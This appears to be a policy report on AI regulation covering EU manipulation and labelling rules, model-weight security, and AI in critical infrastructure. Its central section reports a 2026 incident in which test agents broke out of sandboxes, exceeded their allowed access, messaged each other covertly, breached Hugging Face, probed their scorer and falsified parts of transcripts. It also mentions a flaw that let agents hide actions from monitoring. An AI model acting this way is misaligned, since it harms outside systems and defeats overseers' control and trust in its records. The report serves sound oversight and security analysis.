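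Even a visible label may not make a text much less persuasive to people who keep reading. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. Uuk quotes Walter Pasquarelli of Cambridge University, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made the content. These findings could both be true if labels discourage people from starting a text but don't change how it affects those who finish it.

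### Who must do what in the EU

EU law divides responsibility between the companies that make AI, the organisations that use it and the platforms that spread its output.

| Duty | Who holds it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
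| Mark output so that software can detect it | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Avoid certain harmful manipulative practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate | Very large online platforms and search engines | Four months after the Commission designates the service |

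Samwald and colleagues defined harmful manipulation for the Code of Practice, with particular attention to conversations of several exchanges and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories must assess this risk even if their own frameworks leave it out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

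A developer cannot set this threshold from persuasiveness alone, because the same skill can help a doctor persuade a patient to take medicine. The developer could instead measure how many false claims the model makes when asked to persuade, and how often the model agrees to run fake personas.

**Marking and labelling.** Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers' marks on AI-generated content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to DLA Piper (2026), no single technique can yet meet all four requirements for content that may spread online, so the EU's voluntary code on marking calls for several layers of marking. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing marking metadata, according to IPTC. A company that sells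 another firm's model under its own name can be responsible for meeting the marking duty for its product, according to Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*. The maximum fine for breaching this duty is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

Deployers do not have to label AI text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). This spares newspapers from labelling every article that AI helped to edit. Covert operators will ignore the labelling duty, so the marks that providers add automatically matter more against them.

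Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An honest argument for a tax cut does not meet this test, however persuasive it is. Misuse of a general chatbot is harder to classify, because the manipulative technique may come from the user. According to Uuk, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk says the bans may require safeguards during design and development.

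A newer ban sets out such a design duty in more detail. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image tool can break the rule if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards. Contract terms alone are unlikely to be an adequate safeguard. The Act has no comparable wording for political deception, where the prohibited output would be much harder to define.

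The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must, at least once a year, assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated activity, and must reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

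These duties fall on the platform, not the company whose model generated the posts. A chatbot does not normally share one user's words with the public, although its web search could make it a search engine under the Act.

### Why product liability offers little help

The Product Liability Directive barely covers disinformation, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court similarly held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction.

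A chatbot is software, so a claimant could argue that the defect lies in its design and not in its words. That argument might help an injured person, but the Directive's list of compensable damage does not include a misled electorate or a loss of trust in the news. If fake accounts persuade 5,000 people that their polling station has closed, none of them can claim under the Directive for a lost vote. Preventing such harms therefore falls mainly to public regulators.

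### The free-expression objection

Critics object that rules against manipulation will suppress lawful political speech. People have always used selective facts to persuade each other, and neither a company nor a regulator is a neutral judge of which arguments go too far. Heavy fines also encourage companies to refuse too many requests or remove too much content, so a small charity might lose help that a rich campaign could replace by hiring writers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies controlling persuasive models could tilt public debate by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

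Courts take this objection seriously. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris had challenged the law.

One reply is that many of these measures do not depend on a speaker's opinions. A rule against running 500 fake accounts applies to all parties alike, and investigators can enforce it without deciding whether the posts are true. Machine-readable marks leave the speaker free to publish. Letting others answer bad speech, the usual remedy, also works less well when audiences can't tell which claims are false and one speaker can produce far more claims than anyone can check.

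These replies justify rules against false identities and coordinated deception better than they justify bans on whole subjects or on campaigning. OpenAI's general ban on political campaigning is easy to explain, but it also stops honest candidates from getting help. Anthropic's narrower rule is better in principle, provided the company applies it equally to all sides and lets users appeal.

Watermarks could expose people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. If providers added account numbers to their watermarks, investigators could trace covert operations more easily, but governments could also use the numbers to find dissidents.

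## Securing model weights, test environments and AI agents

Keeping a frontier model on its developer's servers protects the public only if thieves can't copy the weights and the model can't break into other people's computers. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models in their own safety tests had broken into outside systems.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Stolen weights, like openly released weights, come without the safeguards that run on the provider's servers. But a stolen model may be one its developer thought too dangerous to release, or an early version that never had refusal training. The developer may also not know that the copy exists.

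Model weights are large files that take time to copy, which gives the developer some chance of noticing a theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying takes more than nine days. Anthropic described a limit of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

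### The Code's security commitment

Signatories to the Code of Practice must protect a model from theft and unauthorised access, including during training, until they securely delete or publish its weights. They may phase in these protections as the model becomes more capable.

Each signatory first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist. These must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The Code does not name foreign intelligence agencies, but a developer could hardly justify leaving them out if its model would interest them.

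The Code then lists measures, which a signatory may replace with others that achieve the same aims:

- keep a register of every place that stores the weights, and block copying to devices the company does not manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and protect them while the model is running;
- give access only to the people and software that need it;
- screen staff with access, and guard against theft or sabotage by insiders;
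- have independent experts test the defences, and watch for intrusions around the clock.

The Code's section on insiders also covers models that try to copy their own weights or sabotage the company's work. One suggested protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can run programs without affecting other computers.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI found for cyber tasks, this duty could end for many models within a year of release.

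### RAND's security levels

The research institute RAND published a scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attack that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
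| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A draft of the Code made level 3 the minimum, but the final version lets each signatory choose its goal and defend the choice.

Developers' public statements don't match this scale exactly. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter standard should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but that sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers were out of scope. That is close to level 3 but weaker against insiders. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND levels to the industry for different dangers, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research, but it does not show which level the company has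 reached. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes types of control, such as encryption and restricted access, without naming a level.

RAND's table describes attackers by number of people, months and dollars, but AI is making all three less reliable measures of an attacker's capability. If agents can do in a weekend what took ten experts several months, defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it. A developer should therefore test its defences against its own best model as well as against human experts.

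### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and the prototype did most of what followed.

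Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package store on its own network that could fetch files from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to get out of their sandboxes. They also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

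OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. Agents in training runs had reached the internet through the store by 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but those on call advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights. It rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

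By 8 July, agents had found another way out through the rebuilt store. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and broke into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cyber tests.

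*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, they relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable.

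Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden data without using the flaws, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) first stated that they were looking for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the data, so the attack could not have improved their results.

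Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July, says that AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack and that the company reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring detected suspicious activity, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when they found that both involved the same stolen credentials.

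Hugging Face also found that blanket refusals can hinder defenders. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because the records contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the test, removed the package store from this research environment, encrypted the prototype's weights and introduced stronger sandboxes. It now also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it makes the monitoring look somewhat better than it is, because the company had improved its monitors by studying the same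 incident.

### Escapes caused by misconfigured tests

In the other test incidents, the models needed much less ingenuity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that staff had not set up the isolation as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. He said that the models had not defeated the safeguards and that his company fixed the problem the same day. Lahav co-wrote RAND's report on weight security, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the mistake.

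In a separate incident, an AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. A developer therefore can't assume that an escaped agent will reach only technology companies with strong security teams.

In both the tests overseen by Irregular and the Hugging Face incident, the agents could reach the internet although the people running the tests believed the agents were isolated. The tests also asked models to attack computers with some of the usual safeguards off. This made the isolation failure dangerous, whereas it would matter little for a model summarising documents.

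Complete isolation rules out realistic online settings with controlled internet access. According to Bloomberg, Lahav and AISI think such settings may be the best place to test how well some models can hack. A developer can provide this access by approving particular destinations, with their owners' consent, and blocking everything else.

### Requirements that a reviewer can check

| Requirement | What the reviewer checks |
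|---|---|
| No route out by default | Before each run, a test program inside the sandbox tries to reach the internet, other agents and all shared services. Every attempt fails unless a named person has approved the connection |
| Least privilege | Each agent has its own login, which gives access only to what its task requires and expires when the run ends |
| Monitoring that can stop a run | Monitoring covers every agent that uses tools. A severe alert stops the run within 30 minutes unless staff show that it is false, even if nobody answers |
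| Tested shutdown | In an unannounced drill, staff stop every running copy of a chosen model and record how long it takes |
| Notice to outsiders | Staff have a deadline for warning the owner of any system that an agent enters, even if the investigation is unfinished |

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new procedure, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish in that time that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is still developing a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds. The rule should not leave too much to judgement, because after the alert of 27 June staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and still let the run continue.

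The barriers must also be independent. If three barriers each fail in 1% of runs and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together in one run in a million. But if all three depend on the same package store, and a flaw in the store defeats them all, they will fail together in about 1% of runs.

Rare behaviour is likely to occur in a large test. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 200 tried to break out, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 100 attempts. In early experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its released products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. A hundredfold reduction would still leave one attempt in this example, and one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others if they could communicate.

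Developers can also make agents less likely to try to escape a test environment. OpenAI is training its models to report the problem, ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. A reviewer could check this by including some impossible tasks in a well-isolated test and counting how many agents stop.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but a small clinic might learn of one only if the developer told it. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Manifold sells AI security products, but its figures at least suggest that voluntary disclosure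 is slow. A developer should warn affected organisations privately within days, because they may need to change passwords long before the developer can publish a full explanation.

Independent investigators need more than the developer's own account. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. A developer can prepare for this by storing transcripts where agents cannot alter them. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale.

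### Which laws apply before release

The AI Act's research exemption makes it uncertain whether the Act applies, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking a real company is being tested in such conditions. A developer would reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, not accidents. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. The Act expressly requires providers to secure a systemic-risk model and its infrastructure, but a duty to protect outsiders from a model under test has to come from the more general duty to reduce systemic risks.

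California's frontier law clearly covers unreleased models. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. However, most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might qualify, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, but the state would still have to show the increase in risk.

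Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Someone injured by an escaped prototype could therefore lose their case even if its design was plainly unsafe. Companies cannot claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not use it in any case.

**Computer crime.** Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had meant his program to enter other computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company intended the access, or persuade a court that continuing after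 the June warning amounted to intent. Either would be difficult on the published facts. The Act also lets victims sue, but not for negligent software design.

Negligence is probably the best claim for an organisation harmed by an escaped agent, because a company can be negligent whether or not its product is on sale. OpenAI's earlier warnings would help the claimant argue that the danger was foreseeable. However, many American states, England and Germany restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers.

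The clearest legal gap therefore arises when an unreleased model attacks a business and costs it money, though no one intended the attack. No law discussed here gives that business a reliable claim or gives a regulator undisputed power to require safer tests. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would address part of the problem by requiring large developers to have technical means of restraining their models, such as throttling. Two members of Congress introduced it on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

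### Pausing and resuming training

OpenAI stopped all work with the prototype and models derived from it on 25 July. In August, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

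OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company first wanted to harden its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and use smaller training runs to check the safeguards and the models' behaviour. The large run began on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

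During this second pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of the new environments. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* list escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. Attacking the environments this way is a much better test than checking that the settings match the plan, because the July agents used flaws that no plan had covered.

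The decision to resume was still OpenAI's own. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

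A developer could make a pause in training more credible by publishing its conditions for resuming at the start of the pause and having an outside reviewer confirm that it has met them. The reviewer should attack the repaired environment before training restarts. Without outside review, a company losing time to its competitors must judge alone whether its repairs are good enough.

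## Supplying a model to operators of critical infrastructure

A developer can secure its own servers and still supply a model that helps to burst a water main, because the infrastructure operator decides which equipment to connect it to. Security law affects the developer mainly through the operator, which must question suppliers before buying and will write their promises into the contract.

### How NIS2 reaches a supplier

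Article 21 of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires operators to manage the risks to their networks. They must plan for backup and recovery, buy and maintain systems securely, and check that their measures work.

The operator must consider the particular vulnerabilities of each of its direct suppliers, the quality of their products and their security practices, "including their secure development procedures". An operator that buys a model therefore has a legal reason to ask how the developer tested it and who has access to the weights. A developer that has kept a dated record of its safety decisions can use that record to answer many of these questions.

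The measures must be proportionate to the operator's size, its exposure to risk and the likely severity of an incident. A water company can ask for little from the supplier if it uses the model to draft letters, but it needs much more if the model recommends pump settings.

DLA Piper's *NIS2 Directive explained part 3 supply chain security* (2025) warns that operators may have to renegotiate contracts, investigate suppliers more closely and replace those whose security falls short. National laws under NIS2 vary widely, but Institude's *Navigating Supply-Change Security* finds that they largely overlap on supplier risk assessments, supplier inventories and security clauses in contracts. A developer that sells in several EU countries could therefore prepare one standard set of assessment answers and contract clauses, then check each country's additional requirements.

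A contract doesn't relieve the operator of its own duty. Under Article 20, the operator's management must approve and oversee the security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches. So a director who approves the use of a model has a personal reason to ask for evidence.

NIS2 also allows EU bodies to assess the risks of a whole supply chain, and operators must take the results into account. If the Commission selected a widely used frontier model for such an assessment, even a small operator with no bargaining power would benefit from the findings.

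### Design duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 refers to direct suppliers, but a model developer is often an indirect one. Suppose a software firm builds a tool that advises on pump operation, using a frontier model, and sells it to a water company. The water company's duty under NIS2 covers the software firm. The software firm's duty to examine the model comes from Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over other companies' components so that these do not weaken the product's security (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*).

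A downloaded model that the firm builds into its software fits the Act's definition of a component, but a hosted model fits less easily. The firm must still assess the security risks of the environment its product operates in, and it could hardly do this properly without considering the service that produces the advice.

Annex I to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets design requirements that apply from 11 December 2027. The pump adviser must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market. It must also have few openings for an attacker, keep its essential functions available after an incident, and record relevant activity such as changes to data. The manufacturer must list the main software components and fix vulnerabilities without delay.

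The manufacturer must normally provide these fixes for at least five years, or for the product's expected working life if that is shorter. Under the Act's preamble, manufacturers should support industrial control systems for longer, since these often stay in use well beyond five years.

These duties concern security, so they may not cover other dangerous faults. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The manufacturer must therefore fix the adviser if an attacker can take it over by hiding instructions in a maintenance report, but probably not if it tends to recommend too much pressure on cold mornings, even though this fault could do more damage.

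### When the AI Act treats the system as high-risk

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover accuracy and robustness. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed these rules for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. In this sector, they apply only to AI systems used as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

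It is unclear whether a pump adviser is a safety component. SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* quotes the Act's original definition, which includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. The adviser could meet that definition if its advice might burst a water main. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or equipment and that the service can run without. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. On this reading, a model that monitors for dangerous pressure is high-risk, but one that chooses the pressure may not be.

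A supplier shouldn't rely on the narrower reading, because a court may give the definition more weight than the preamble. It also can't yet rely on the 2026 reform that narrows what counts as a safety component. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date the new provisions apply, eight months after the high-risk duties begin for infrastructure.

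A water company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a safety component becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore relieve a developer of the duty to help the customers who need its help most. A developer that advertises to utilities while its terms forbid such use would have a much weaker claim to this exemption.

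The two Acts are more compatible on cyber security. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirements if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The supplier can use much of the same evidence for both.

### American sector rules and joint guidance

The United States has no general equivalent of NIS2, so the rules that affect a developer depend on the customer's sector. Companies that run the main electricity grid must follow reliability standards, one of which requires a plan for supply chain risk. The plan must cover how suppliers will disclose vulnerabilities and how the company will check that software is genuine. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline operators to strengthen their defences,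 including the separation between office and control networks.

Water systems have weaker rules. Systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their computers and prepare an emergency plan. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cyber security to the states' routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. A developer may therefore get detailed questions from a grid company and none from a water company whose equipment is easier to attack.

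The Department of Homeland Security published a framework in November 2024 that divided responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud companies, developers, operators and others. It was voluntary, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, so the framework is now mainly of historical interest.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with other American agencies and partners from six countries, is the most detailed current advice. It is voluntary too, but it may carry some legal weight in Europe, because NIS2 requires operators to take account of the state of the art and the German and Dutch cyber security agencies helped write the guidance. A regulator could reasonably ask an operator why it had ignored the advice.

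### Whether to use a model at all

CISA and its partners advise operators to first consider whether an established tool would meet their needs. In their invented example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing AI, it sets targets that include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also requires false alarms to be rare, because staff who receive too many will stop paying attention. If existing software can meet these targets, the company has no good reason to add a system that is harder to understand and gives attackers another way in.

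Small predictive models already run close to the equipment, for example to detect unusual vibration in a pump. Large language models typically run on the business network, using data the operator has exported from the plant. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information. An operator that follows this advice will also avoid the uses that most clearly fall into the AI Act's high-risk category.

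### Advice or direct control

When a model only gives advice, a person can catch its mistakes, but when the model has direct control, a problem can grow before anyone notices. The agencies therefore recommend limiting direct control unless a person can intervene.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think. A system that recommends 2,000 settings a day, running around the clock, produces one every 43 seconds. Staff who have to review each one will soon approve nearly all of them. An operator could instead let conventional control software make small changes within a tested range and send only the larger ones to an engineer. If that leaves 20 decisions a day, the engineer has time to check each one against other readings.

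Staff also need to understand when the model is likely to fail. The joint guidance recommends training them to check its output against other sources, including temperature and vibration readings and their own senses. This training has to continue once the system is running, because people who rely on a model for years may lose the skills they need to work without it.

### Limits that work independently of the model

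An interlock is a device or separate program that blocks a dangerous action even if the main controls command it. For example, it might stop a pump when the pressure reaches a fixed limit.

Consider an invented waterworks where a model recommends 2,000 settings a day, which the control system carries out unless an interlock blocks them. If 0.1% of the settings are unsafe, the model produces two unsafe settings a day, or 730 a year. If the interlock misses 1% of these, about seven a year reach the equipment:

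2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 365 = 7.3

This multiplication is correct only if the interlock's 1% miss rate still holds when the model is wrong, which it won't if both rely on the same false information. Suppose that on one day a year a pressure sensor reads far too low. The model keeps setting the pressure higher, and 10% of its settings that day are unsafe. The interlock uses the same sensor, so it detects no danger and lets all 200 unsafe settings through.

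| Invented example | Unsafe settings that reach the equipment in a year |
|---|---|
| The interlock always misses 1% | about 7 |
| One day of false data misleads both the model and the interlock | about 207 |
| The same day of false data, with a model ten times as accurate on all other days | about 201 |
| The same day of false data, with a separate, accurate sensor for the interlock | about 9 |

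A second sensor removes almost all of the added danger here, while a better model barely helps. The 200 settings are also worse than 200 scattered mistakes would be, because the errors on the day of false data all push the pressure in the same direction. After a mistake on an ordinary day, the next recommendation arrives 43 seconds later and may correct it.

Attackers have already falsified this kind of information. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* describes a CISA warning that hackers linked to Iran had disrupted industrial controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. If an attacker did this at the waterworks, the false data could also mislead an engineer checking the model's advice. The interlock's sensor should therefore be wired directly to the interlock, separately from the network that supplies the model's data.

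The model must not be able to change the interlock either. For the controllers in the Iranian campaign, CISA recommended setting a physical switch to the "run" position, which prevents remote reprogramming, and an attacker who controls the model cannot turn that switch.

The operator also needs evidence for the 1% figure. The interlock would have to catch 299 unsafe settings in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. The calculation is the same as for a developer's misuse tests. Some trials should use deliberately false sensor readings, since an interlock can pass every test with accurate readings and still fail completely when they are false.

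### Running the plant without the model

The operator should decide in advance when to stop using the model and what will replace it. The joint guidance recommends setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. For the waterworks, one trigger might be three blocked settings in an hour.

Operators may not be able to sustain manual operation for long. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that wants resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy. The other 85% might still keep part of the service running, but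 an operator should not assume that its staff can replace a failed system for a week.

Conventional automation is usually the better first fallback, with manual operation as the second. The operator can test both by switching the model off for a full shift without warning the control room. If the staff struggle, the plant depends on the model more than its managers intended.

### Keeping the model away from the control network

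A model can give useful advice without a permanent connection into the plant. The preferred arrangement in the joint guidance is for the control network to send selected readings out without letting the model open a connection back in. The operator can enforce this with equipment that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. An engineer then reads the advice on another computer and enters any change by hand.

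This works only for advice and is too slow for equipment that must react within seconds. It suits hosted frontier models well, because an attacker who takes over the provider's servers can send bad advice but can't use the link to reach the pumps.

An attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico shows why this separation matters. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models while moving through the utility's office systems. Claude identified a gateway linked to the industrial equipment as a potentially critical target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the control systems. The failure doesn't prove that network separation stopped them, but Dragos recommends separation as one of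 the basic defences.

Separation can also fail, so the equipment behind the barrier needs its own protection. *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026) describes advice to divide control networks into zones joined by defined connections. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the National Security Agency wants owners of military and other national security systems to assume that an attacker may already be inside and to keep checking every user and device. Old industrial equipment often cannot run these checks itself, so operators often have to run them on the connections around it.

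The operator should also limit the information it sends out. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years, whereas one day's pressure readings reveal much less. A model that predicts pump failures may need the readings but probably doesn't need the diagrams.

### What the supplier should disclose and promise

The joint guidance gives operators a good starting list for negotiating with suppliers. The table restates that list as contract terms, except for the last row, which is not from the guidance.

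| Subject | What the contract should contain |
|---|---|
| The model's location | Who hosts the model and where, and whether the product can run on the operator's premises or without a constant internet connection |
| Components | A list of the software in the product, including the model and its version |
| Operating data | Whether the supplier may train on the data, where it keeps the data and how it encrypts them |
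| Faults | A warning when the supplier finds signs that the model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action |
| Control over AI features | The operator's right to switch them off and keep using the rest of the product |
| Changes | Notice before the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its filters, with time to test the new version |

The promise about faults is especially valuable because it covers what the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Under it, a supplier that discovered the cold-morning problem would have to warn the water company even though no attacker could exploit it. To keep this promise, a software firm needs the same promise from the model's developer, which is likely to hear about such faults first.

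A small utility often can't dictate terms to a frontier developer, and it may recover little money even if the supplier breaks the contract. Suppose a utility pays €20,000 a year for a model, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If bad advice from the model causes €5 million of damage to the utility's own equipment, the utility can recover at most 0.4% of its loss under the contract, unless the law overrides the limit.

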